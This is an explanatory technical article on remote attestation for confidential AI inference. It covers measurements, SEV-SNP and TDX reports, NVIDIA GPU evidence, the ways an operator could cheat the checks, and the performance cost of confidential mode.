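# Remote attestation for confidential AI workloads, and tying keys to measured software

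## What remote attestation shows, and the two ways to protect a key

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and software state. The distant party checks this evidence before deciding whether to share its secrets with the machine. In AI services, these secrets are mostly users' prompts and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy like any other file. Both are often stored or processed on servers that belong to someone else.

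Suppose a model owner serves its model from GPU servers run by another company, the operator. The model owner sends the operator the encrypted weights, and a hospital sends prompts containing patient records to the running model. The hospital has to trust the operator's administrators not to read the prompts and the model owner's software not to keep a copy. The model owner has to trust the operator not to copy the weights once they are decrypted on its machines. The operator has less to lose, but it wants customers, so it has a reason to show that it cannot see the data passing through its servers.

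Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the same three parties and assumes that each treats the other two as possible attackers. Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Contracts and audits can support the trust the parties need, while attestation replaces part of that trust with a check that the hospital or the model owner can run from its own premises.

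### The gap that encryption leaves

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (being processed). Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit well. The weights can be encrypted on the operator's disks, and the hospital's prompt can cross the internet over an encrypted connection.

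The weights and the patient records are hard to protect while the model runs. Inference, the computation of a model's answer, consists largely of multiplying matrices of weights by numbers that represent the prompt, and the processor needs the unencrypted values to do it. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for AI inference. The weights and records are therefore unencrypted in memory during inference. The operating system can read that memory, as can the hypervisor (the program the operator uses to run several virtual machines on one server) and anyone who controls either.

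A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor or GPU whose memory the hardware shields from the host's owner and operating system. The protection has to be in hardware because each layer of software depends on the one beneath it, so a hypervisor could switch off a defence running inside a virtual machine. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the protected region is a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The hardware encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), and it detects attempts to corrupt the memory or restore old contents.

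The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or altering its data and from altering its code. Protecting the code matters as much as keeping the data secret. An operator that could replace the inference program with its own could use that program to send the patient records anywhere, without reading the TEE's memory from outside.

The consortium lists the ability to produce signed evidence among the features that a TEE *may* have, but its definition of confidential computing requires an attested TEE. Attestation is needed because, to an outsider such as the hospital, a server with a TEE looks just like a server whose owner merely claims to have one.

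The hardware's protection has limits. The consortium's stated aim is to make attacks on running data uneconomic, and it does not claim absolute security. It excludes attacks on availability, so the operator can always switch the server off. Side channels also remain a concern, because an attacker who times a computation or measures its power use can sometimes infer the secret inside. The sources disagree about physical attacks. The consortium counts basic ones, such as monitoring a memory bus, as in scope and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, treats TEEs as defences against software attackers only and concludes that users must judge the physical setting separately. This matters to the hospital because the operator has the machine in its own building.

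### Who takes part in an attestation

The common vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, defines the roles below. Two of its use cases closely match the example. In one, a manufacturer releases a model's decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. In the other, a holder of health data releases its records on the same condition.

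| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own hardware and software | The operator's GPU server |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a policy and issues a result | A checking service, which the hospital, the model owner or a third party may run |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital, before it sends a prompt; the model owner's key service, before it releases the key to the weights |
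| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs reliably | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that approved software should produce | The manufacturer for firmware, the model owner for the inference program |

The hospital stores the verifier's public key and accepts results signed by the verifier. The verifier stores the manufacturer's public key. The manufacturer has certified a signing key whose private half exists only inside the chip, so a valid signature on the evidence indicates a genuine chip. The hospital now relies on the manufacturer and whoever runs the verifier, instead of the operator's word about its own server. If the operator runs the verifier, the hospital has gained very little. A cautious hospital can run the verifier itself, or require an outside verifier to go through attestation before accepting its results.

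An endorsement usually covers a whole make of device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. A check that accepts every healthy laptop from the right manufacturer would also let in other people's laptops. Likewise, evidence that a chip is genuine does not by itself show that it is in the operator's data centre.

### Measurements and the extend rule

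A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration, recorded by hardware or a lower software layer. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a digest. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest or to work back from a digest to an input. The digest can therefore identify the software, since changing even one character of the inference program changes its digest.

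A server loads many components as it starts, and the hardware has little protected storage in which to record them. It therefore folds each new digest into a register that already holds the earlier ones. Where H is the hash function and || means writing two values one after the other, the rule is:

`new = H(old || H(component))`

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) calls this operation "extend" and specifies it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most computers. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) gives the general form, in which the hash covers the old value and any new data. Here the new data is the component's digest.

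As a toy example, let H divide a number by 97 and keep the remainder, and write every value with two digits. The register starts at 00. The server loads firmware with digest 12, then an operating system kernel with digest 45, then the inference program with digest 30. The first step hashes 0012, which leaves 12. The second hashes 1245, which leaves 81. The third hashes 8130, which leaves 79. A verifier that knows the three approved digests can repeat the calculation and expect the register to hold 79.

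| What the server loads, by digest | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software in the approved order: 12, 45, 30 | 12 | 81 | 79 |
| The same software, last two swapped: 12, 30, 45 | 12 | 66 | 49 |
| An altered kernel: 12, 52, 30 | 12 | 88 | 03 |

The final value changes if any component changes or if the same components load in a different order. Order matters because a system that starts a program before applying the security settings meant to restrain it differs from one that applies those settings first.

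The toy example also shows why the hash must be strong. After the altered kernel, the register holds 88. An attacker can restore the approved value, 79, by adding a last component with digest 09, because 8809 leaves a remainder of 79. With SHA-384, which real systems use, nobody knows a practical way to find a digest that does this. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM, that software cannot remove a measurement once the register holds it, because extending is a one-way hash.

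Software must be measured before it runs, so that it can't falsify the measurement. In the layered arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues describe, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. No layer may alter its own measurement. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so an endorser must vouch for it.

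A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. If the approved inference program logs every prompt, the server will still produce the expected measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the program's source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it. The measurement is also a record of what was loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a passed check as evidence that a system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE". An attacker who exploits a bug in the program an hour later may leave the measurement unchanged.

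### Nonces

A signature does not expire by itself. The operator could start the approved software on Monday, save the signed evidence, restart the server with altered software on Tuesday and pass the hospital's signature check by sending Monday's evidence.

The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The hospital's verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the server, whose hardware includes it in the evidence before signing. If the signed evidence contains the same number, the hardware signed it after the verifier chose the nonce. Monday's recording lacks the new nonce, so it fails the check. Timestamps could do the same job, but many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock.

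A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed measurements may date from the last start-up, weeks earlier, and the server's state can change immediately after it signs. The nonce also does not show that the signing chip is at the other end of the hospital's connection.

### Confidential inference and the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply this machinery to AI models with two separate aims, and a system may pursue either or both.

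The first goal is to protect prompts and answers so that only the user and the model can read them. This fails if the operator's front end decrypts the prompt before passing it to the TEE, however good the TEE is. The hospital must therefore encrypt its prompt so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it. The paper treats the hospital's ability to check that program as optional, but a hospital that can't check it has to trust the model owner as well as the hardware.

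The second aim is to protect the model's weights and architecture. For this, the paper requires that the owner be able to confirm which program will receive them. It cites a RAND report on securing model weights, which strongly recommends confidential computing for models so dangerous that their owners must plan for theft by states.

Both aims are harder to achieve because large models run on accelerators, mostly GPUs, which are separate devices from the CPU. Weights and prompts have to travel between the two, and a TEE that covers only the CPU leaves them exposed on the way. The paper gives two ways to include the accelerator in the TEE.

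An accelerator with its own TEE receives encrypted data, decrypts it in private memory, disables its debugging features while it works on the data, and produces its own evidence. In one variant, only the accelerator can use the decryption key, so the CPU forwards data it cannot read and needs no TEE. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. Current systems that pair Intel TDX with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect both the CPU and the GPU, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* notes that they encrypt the links between CPU and GPU and among GPUs. A verifier of these systems needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

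An accelerator that has no TEE, or has it turned off, can be *bridged from a CPU enclave* (another word for a TEE), which treats the accelerator as an extension of itself. Hardware rules can reserve access to the accelerator for the CPU's TEE, for example by allowing only certain processor cores to reach it. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, can count as the TEE, which is simpler but lets an attacker target an entire operating system. According to the paper, bridging is not fully secure because data passes from the CPU to the GPU unencrypted.

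Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) shows the extra trust this requires. Because not all accelerators supported confidential computing, the company was exploring a small trusted "loader" in its own virtual machine. The loader decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The rest of the inference server, which is much larger and changes often, handles only encrypted data. Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor for the time being. In the hospital's case, that would mean trusting the operator's hypervisor, whereas a full TEE would remove that need.

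Accelerators with their own TEEs have since become more common. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists several companies with confidential inference in production by mid-2026, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, as well as a preview from Microsoft Azure.

### Two ways to protect a key

The model owner cannot build the decryption key into the inference program, because the program's image is open to inspection and anyone who took it apart would find the key. The key must come from outside after the program has started, and whoever holds it needs a rule for who may receive it or use it.

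One way to protect a key is to prevent it from being copied. A non-extractable key stays inside a security chip or a key management service (KMS), which decrypts data on request but does not release the key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a person using a KMS needs authorisation to call the service, rather than knowledge of the key, to decrypt model weights. An attacker who breaks in cannot take the key, but anyone who can reach the interface with an accepted credential can still use it, from any program.

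The other way to protect a key is to check which software is asking for it. The keeper of a measurement-bound key releases it, or lets a program use it, only when the requesting software has an approved measurement. A request from altered software fails even if it carries the right password. Arthur and Challener note that the registers that hold measurements in a TPM can restrict the use of other objects in the chip. A remote key service can apply the same condition. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a prototype much like the hospital's case. An encrypted AI model processes sample health data in the cloud, and the key to the model goes only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

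The two protections are independent, so a key can be kept in a chip that never exports it and also work only for approved software. In the NIST prototype, the key is measurement-bound but leaves the system that stores it, because the attested machine receives the key itself. The model owner therefore has to decide whether it is enough that nobody can copy the key to its weights, or whether the key should also work only for software the owner has approved.

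## Producing evidence from the processor and the GPU

A key service that releases keys only to approved software needs evidence of which software is requesting them. Two chips on the operator's server produce this evidence. The CPU, from AMD or Intel, signs a report on the confidential VM that runs the inference program, and the GPU, from NVIDIA, signs a report on itself. A verifier must check both reports and also needs a reason to believe that the two chips are working together.

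### Starting a VM under AMD SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential VMs. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out how a VM starts under it. The main component is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon as the CPU's main cores. It starts before them, runs its own firmware and holds keys that software on the main cores cannot read. The operator's hypervisor still decides when a VM starts and which memory it gets, but only the Secure Processor can turn that memory into a confidential VM. The launch goes as follows:

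1. The Secure Processor generates a new encryption key for the VM and loads it into the memory controller over a path that the hypervisor cannot reach.
2. The hypervisor hands over the VM's initial memory one page (4 KB) at a time. For each page, the Secure Processor updates a running hash, the launch digest.
3. The hypervisor signals the end of the launch. The Secure Processor fixes the digest, and the VM begins to run.

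Step 2 is a longer form of the extend rule:

`new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)`

The hash includes each page's address because otherwise a hypervisor could load approved pages in the wrong places and assemble a different program from them. The Secure Processor leaves the contents of a few pages out of the hash. One of these pages holds random keys, new at each launch, that the VM later uses to encrypt its requests to the Secure Processor. If the hash covered these keys, the same software would give a different digest at each launch, and nobody could publish a reference value.

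In a typical launch, the digest covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a temporary file system the kernel uses while starting), the kernel command line (the options the kernel starts with) and the initial state of the CPU's registers. It does not cover disks the VM mounts later or code the VM downloads.

The hospital can calculate the expected digest itself with an open-source tool if it can rebuild every component byte for byte. This is hard because a compiler that writes a build timestamp into a file will change the digest.

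By default, the verifier detects an altered image only when it reads the report, after the image has already run. The model owner can stop an altered image from running by using an ID block, a signed statement of the expected digest and launch rules. The hypervisor passes the ID block to the Secure Processor, which won't start the VM if the digest or rules don't match or the signature is invalid.

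The report then includes a hash of the key that signed the ID block, so a verifier can accept any VM that the model owner has signed instead of keeping a list of approved digests. This is convenient when the software changes every week, but it gives the hospital weaker assurance, because the hospital then accepts whatever the model owner signs, including versions that nobody outside the company has inspected.

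### The SEV-SNP report

Once the VM is running, its software can request a report of about 1 KB. How much a verifier can trust each field depends on which party filled it in.

| Field | What it holds | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The launch digest | The Secure Processor |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes of any data, such as a verifier's nonce | Software in the VM |
| HOST_DATA | Data from outside the VM | The hypervisor |
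| POLICY | Launch rules, including whether debugging is allowed | Whoever launches the VM |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST | Hash of the key that signed the ID block | The Secure Processor |
| REPORTED_TCB | Firmware and microcode versions tied to the signing key | The Secure Processor |
| CHIP_ID | A value unique to the physical chip | The Secure Processor |

Checking POLICY is as important as checking the launch digest. If POLICY allows debugging, the hypervisor can have the VM's memory decrypted even when the digest is correct.

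REPORT_DATA carries nonces, hashes of encryption keys and hashes of documents too long for its 64 bytes. These values can be trusted only as far as the software that writes them. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the VM before it requests a report can make the report commit to a key that the attacker holds, and the signature and launch digest would still be correct.

HOST_DATA comes from the operator's side, so it is not evidence about the VM by itself. It becomes useful if the measured software reads and acts on it. For example, the hypervisor could pass in the hash of a configuration file, and the software in the VM could refuse any file with a different hash. The verifier could then tell from the report which configuration the VM accepted.

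The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that AMD calls the VCEK. It uses a one-way function to derive this key from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture and from the firmware versions. A firmware update therefore produces a new key, and a verifier can reject signatures from versions with known flaws. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each family of processors, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each VCEK. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one.

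Some cloud providers don't want customers to tell their machines apart, so AMD also offers them a signing key, the VLEK, whose certificate does not identify the chip. The hospital can still check that the chip is genuine, but it loses one way to check whether the chip belongs to the operator. With either key, the hospital can trust the signature only while the secrets in the hardware stay secret, and researchers have already extracted them from one generation of AMD chips.

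### Intel TDX: one launch measurement and four runtime registers

An SEV-SNP report has a single measurement, which the Secure Processor fixes at launch. Intel TDX also has registers that software can extend after launch. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes these registers and reports the company's test of TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on early-access Google Cloud machines.

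The launch measurement, MRTD, covers the VM's initial memory, usually its firmware. The firmware and the programs it starts then record later components in four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, using the extend rule. By convention, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration and the VM's virtual hardware, and RTMR1 covers the bootloader or kernel that the firmware starts. RTMR2 covers what the bootloader loads, such as the initial ramdisk and the command line. RTMR3 is free for software to use while the VM runs.

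CENSUS tried to predict these values for an Ubuntu image. It combined the kernel, initial ramdisk and command line into one file, started it on Google's servers and compared the registers in the quote with values from the VM's boot log. RTMR1 matched exactly. RTMR2 remained at zero, as expected when the firmware starts the combined file directly, without a separate bootloader. A verifier therefore has to know how a VM boots to tell whether a zero is a warning. CENSUS did not calculate RTMR0 in advance because that register varied with events during start-up. It reproduced MRTD with a tool from Google, but Google had not published the source code of the firmware that MRTD identifies.

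A TDX VM can't sign its own quote. The steps are:

1. Software in the VM requests a local report from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs. It supplies 64 bytes of its own, called REPORTDATA, which play the same part as REPORT_DATA under SEV-SNP.
2. The CPU adds an authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key inside that CPU.
3. The hypervisor carries the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs in its own TEE outside the VM.
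4. The Quoting Enclave checks the code, which would fail if the hypervisor had altered the report, and signs the result. This is the quote.

A certificate chain connects the Quoting Enclave's signing key to a key specific to the processor and then to Intel's root certificate. CENSUS rebuilt the Quoting Enclave from source and got the expected hash. The quote includes a measurement of the TDX module, MRSEAM, but CENSUS could not check it the same way because, in April 2025, Intel offered no way for outsiders to rebuild the module. CENSUS also noted that Intel can derive the processor-specific private key and could therefore sign a false quote. It considered this unlikely, but it means that a quote protects the hospital against the operator and not against Intel.

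### How the container and the weights enter the chain

The SEV-SNP launch digest and MRTD cover only the early part of start-up, when the VM's memory does not yet contain the inference program or the model weights. The program usually arrives later as a container image, which packages it with the libraries it needs. The weights are a separate file that may be hundreds of gigabytes. The program and weights become part of the evidence only if software that has already been measured checks them before using them.

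Under SEV-SNP, a model owner can make the 48-byte launch digest cover the GPU driver, the inference program and the model weights. The owner builds a disk image that contains the driver and the program's container, then computes a tree of hashes over the disk's blocks. The root hash, at the top of the tree, changes if any block changes. The owner writes it into the kernel command line, which the launch digest covers. While the VM runs, a Linux kernel feature called dm-verity hashes each block as it is read and rejects any that does not match the tree. The container includes the expected hash of the weight file, and the inference program checks the file against this hash while loading it.

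Under TDX, measured software can instead extend the container's digest into RTMR3 just before starting it. The model owner can then release a new container without rebuilding the rest of the VM, and the quote still identifies the container that ran.

If a link is missing, the operator can change that component without changing the evidence:

| Component outside the chain | What the operator could do |
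|---|---|
| Kernel command line | Start the approved kernel with the disk check switched off |
| Container image, fetched by name after start-up | Supply another program under the same name, such as one that logs prompts |
| Weight file | Substitute a different model, so that the hospital receives answers from a model the owner never released |
| GPU driver | Alter the software that sets up encryption with the GPU |

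Even a complete chain only identifies software. A launch hash does not show that the software is free of bugs, and an image with a backdoor still has a valid hash.

### The GPU's own report

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first commercial GPU line with confidential computing. NVIDIA has published only outlines of the design, and much of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University therefore reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They intercepted traffic between the drivers and the GPU's internal processors and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. An earlier version of the paper was titled *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

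The GPU's evidence starts with the device identity key, a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at manufacture. NVIDIA certifies the corresponding public key through a certificate chain that ends at its root certificate. In a post on its newer Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA states that the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks its own firmware, then checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. Different firmware gives a different attestation key, so the signing key, like the report, depends on the firmware, much as with AMD's VCEK.

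Next, the GPU and its driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, set up a shared secret. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets a device identify itself and agree on keys. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret, according to both Gu and colleagues and CENSUS. Each key covers one kind of traffic in one direction.

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the encrypted data travels in both directions through a buffer in ordinary shared memory.

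Finally, software in the VM requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurement records, the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware), and a signature made with the attestation key. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. If they match, the VM can put the GPU into a "ready" state in which it accepts work. CENSUS found that the report does not include the ready state, so a remote verifier has to rely on software in the VM to confirm it.

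Confidential mode also blocks the host's usual means of controlling a GPU. Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of the H100's control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, about 8% of the reads returned data. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned data. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these locations do, and the team asked the company why they need to stay visible.

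The researchers also examined six data paths between the VM and the GPU. Most of the commands and bulk transfers they could observe were encrypted, but some surrounding information was not. The driver signs the commands that erase freed GPU memory but does not encrypt them, so a hostile host could read them. The host could also see when the driver issued other commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The duration of larger transfers revealed something about their size. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU, carries the weights and prompts, but the researchers could not determine how well that path is protected because the relevant software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of the leaks they describe exposes a prompt directly, but they tested only one GPU and could observe it only from outside the chip.

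CENSUS emphasises another gap in the GPU's report. The report measures the firmware that the driver loads but provides no reliable evidence about the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session or copy the data before encrypting it. The GPU's evidence is therefore sound only if the CPU's evidence covers the driver, for instance through the dm-verity disk.

### Joining the two reports

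The verifier can now obtain two valid reports, one under AMD's or Intel's root certificate and one under NVIDIA's, but the operator could still cheat. It could start the approved VM and attach a GPU with confidential mode off. The weights and patient records would then sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, which the host's administrators can read over the connection to the CPU. The CPU's report would be correct and pass its check, because the VM is unaltered. For the GPU, the operator could send last week's report from a confidential H100 in another rack, and that report would also pass its own check.

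The verifier should send one fresh nonce and require it in both the processor's report and the GPU's report. It can then reject an old GPU report, and the operator can't combine reports from two separate attestations.

The shared nonce is necessary but not sufficient, because the operator could pass it to the H100 in the other rack and receive a fresh report from there. To prevent this, the measured software in the VM has to request the GPU's report itself, over the same SPDM session that will later carry the weights. The GPU that answers is then the one that holds the session's keys. The software can also put a hash of the GPU's report, together with the nonce, into REPORT_DATA, so that the CPU's signature covers both.

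If the operator later swaps the GPU, the replacement lacks the session keys, so it cannot decrypt what the driver sends. The driver would have to set up a new session, and the software in the VM should then attest the new GPU before using it. On a server with eight GPUs, the verifier needs evidence for each one, since each holds part of the model.

In practice the joining can be awkward. CENSUS wanted to use Intel's service for checking CPU and GPU evidence together, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time. The team built its own sequence instead:

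1. The client sends a nonce to the VM. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate, and returns a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
2. The client checks the quote, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server on the other end uses the same certificate.
3. Over this connection, the client asks for the GPU's evidence. The VM generates a second nonce, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready, and obtains an attestation token from NVIDIA's checking service.
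4. The client checks the token and uploads its work over the same connection.

CENSUS uses two different nonces, and the client does not choose the second. The link between the processor and GPU evidence depends on the certificate and on the client's trust in the program that attested the GPU. The method is sound if that program is part of the measured software. If the VM loads it after start-up without measuring it, the operator could replace it with one that fetches a token for some other GPU.

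*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a GPU token in the evidence for every computation that uses a GPU. If the operator attaches a GPU without a TEE, the verifier notices that the token is missing. The paper's threat model excludes physical swaps of the GPU, and its formal proof assumes that the VM and the GPU are a single trusted unit, so the proof does not test the link between them.

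### Evidence about one program or one answer

Someone may still be working inside an approved VM. Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, which starts and manages them across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a shell inside a confidential VM as its most privileged user. The hardware does not stop this because the shell runs inside the protected memory, and the launch digest does not change.

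EnclaveX adds a measurement of the individual application. A module in the VM's kernel takes this measurement, and the CPU's evidence covers the module because the VM's boot measurements include it. A separate service keeps each user's policy. It runs in its own TEE, and users can attest it. When a VM starts, the module sends the service the CPU and GPU reports and receives a signing key. It then hashes the inference program, signs the hash and submits it. If the hash fits the policy, the service sends the program its secrets. An administrator's shell is a different program, so it receives none. The module also turns off the kernel's functions for dumping memory, so that the administrator can't copy the keys out of the running program.

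In a test of 100 attestations on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H200, attesting the VM and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application step added about 0.015 seconds. These are best-case times. The verifier ran on the same machine, so there was no network delay, and the test application did nothing except exit. The test had to skip Intel's signature check because the processor was a pre-production model, and it also skipped GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise.

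In the tested configuration, EnclaveX relies on the VM's memory encryption and adds none of its own. The VM's kernel is therefore the barrier between the application and an administrator inside the VM, and a kernel bug could remove that barrier.

PAL\*M concerns computations instead of programs. The hospital may want to know that an answer came from a particular model, or that the model achieved the test score its owner advertises. Under PAL\*M, software in a TDX VM hashes the inputs of an operation, runs it on the CPU and an H100, and hashes the outputs. It then binds the name of the operation, the requester's challenge and the hashes to the quote through REPORTDATA. For a test score, the inputs are the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and the test questions. The model owner can thus show the hospital a score without handing over the weights. The attestation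 shows that the software computed this score from these inputs, but not whether the test is relevant to clinical use.

Training data posed a technical problem. Large datasets stay on the operator's disk, and training programs read their records in random order. An ordinary chained hash would give a different result for each order, while a single hash at the start would miss changes that the operator made afterwards. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results together, modulo a 2048-bit prime:

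`dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × …`

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but each hash includes the record's index, so the product changes if the operator returns record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

The share of the running time spent on hashing depends on how much other work is done. When the data stayed on disk, PAL\*M's measurements accounted for 5.6% of the running time when training a small model, at most 2.3% when fine-tuning three larger ones, and about 38% when preparing a dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose weights occupy 15 GB, a proof for one prompt took 43 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the same work without measurement. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds, compared with 227. Hashing took 27 to 28 seconds in both cases, almost all of it spent on the weights. A server that hashed its weights once,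 when loading them, could spread this time over all its later answers.

### GPU generations and the price in speed

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's direct link, NVLink. Gu and colleagues could assign only one of their server's eight H100s to a confidential VM, because their system did not yet support confidential mode across several GPUs. CENSUS also could not divide an H100 among several confidential VMs. With the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA supports confidential computing on up to eight GPUs at once and encrypts NVLink traffic in its B200 and B300 (Blackwell Ultra) servers.

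The connection to the CPU may change next. The TDISP standard would let a confidential VM control a device directly, so data would no longer have to pass through a shared buffer. AMD's SEV-SNP report already includes an indicator for AMD's equivalent feature. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* notes that the hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for the system it tested in June 2026.

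That benchmark gives the most careful account of confidential mode's performance overhead. Confidential.ai, which also produced the SEV-SNP primer, used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. It ran each workload with confidential mode on and then off, using the same disks and GPUs. The table shows its results beside two others.

| Hardware and workload | Source | Throughput lost |
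|---|---|---|
| One H200, 8-billion-parameter model, short prompts and answers | Schambach and colleagues | 35–63% |
| One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard serving software | Blackwell benchmark | 34–39% |
| One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | Blackwell benchmark | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | Blackwell benchmark | 1.5% |
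| Eight B200s, same model | Blackwell benchmark | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | Blackwell benchmark | 10–13% |
| B300 server, 397-billion-parameter model | NVIDIA | 1.0–7.5% |

The range is wide because the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, while communication slows down. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work to the GPU. vLLM, a popular serving program, made about 185 submissions per text-generation step. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Software that bundles submissions and copies finished tokens in the background avoids most of this loss. The high figures therefore mostly reflect software not adapted to confidential mode, although the H200 and B200 tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the hardware.

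Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduces NVLink's bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and the effect on users depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange the most while processing the prompt, so the loss is larger for short answers. On eight B200s, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. A hospital that sends long records and wants a one-line classification would see a loss near the top of that range.

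NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its own table covers 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two lose 2% or less, and the worst loses 7.5%. The claim is accurate as a best case, but a range of 93 to 99% would describe the results better.

Neither Blackwell test measured how long attestation takes. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up, and adds nothing to individual requests. On that schedule, the 1.16 seconds that Schambach and colleagues recorded would hardly matter. Loading the weights may take longer, because encrypted transfers from the CPU to the GPU ran 15 to 19 times slower than unencrypted ones in the B200 tests.

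## Checking evidence and issuing attestation tokens

The operator's server can now produce a signed report from its processor and one from each of its GPUs. The hospital can't do much with the hashes and version numbers in these reports until a verifier compares them with expected values. The verifier then signs a result, usually as a short-lived token, and the hospital or the model owner's key service decides what to do with it.

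### Where the expected values come from

The verifier needs reference values for the model owner's VM image, the processor's firmware and each GPU's firmware. Different parties publish these values in different ways.

The model owner can publish its source code with a reproducible build, which gives the same file, byte for byte, whoever compiles it. The hospital, or an auditor it pays, can then calculate the image's digest instead of trusting the one the owner provides.

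A signed manifest, the publisher's signed list of components and digests, requires more trust because the hospital learns that the model owner approved a digest but can't tell which source code produced it. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes manifests, which the software's maker writes, from measurements, which the device produces. It recommends keeping the maker's signature on a manifest even inside a signed token, so that the receiver can check it directly.

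NVIDIA publishes a manifest for each version of its GPU driver and each version of the VBIOS. The hospital can use these to confirm that a GPU runs what NVIDIA released, but it cannot rebuild the closed firmware.

None of these methods stops a model owner from validly signing a special build that logs prompts and having the operator run it for one hospital only. A transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly remove entries from, makes such a build harder to hide. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) mentions Project Oak, a Google project that puts a signed endorsement of each program's measurement in such a log, where software on the user's side checks for it. A special build would then either fail the check or leave a public entry, which helps only if somebody reads the log.

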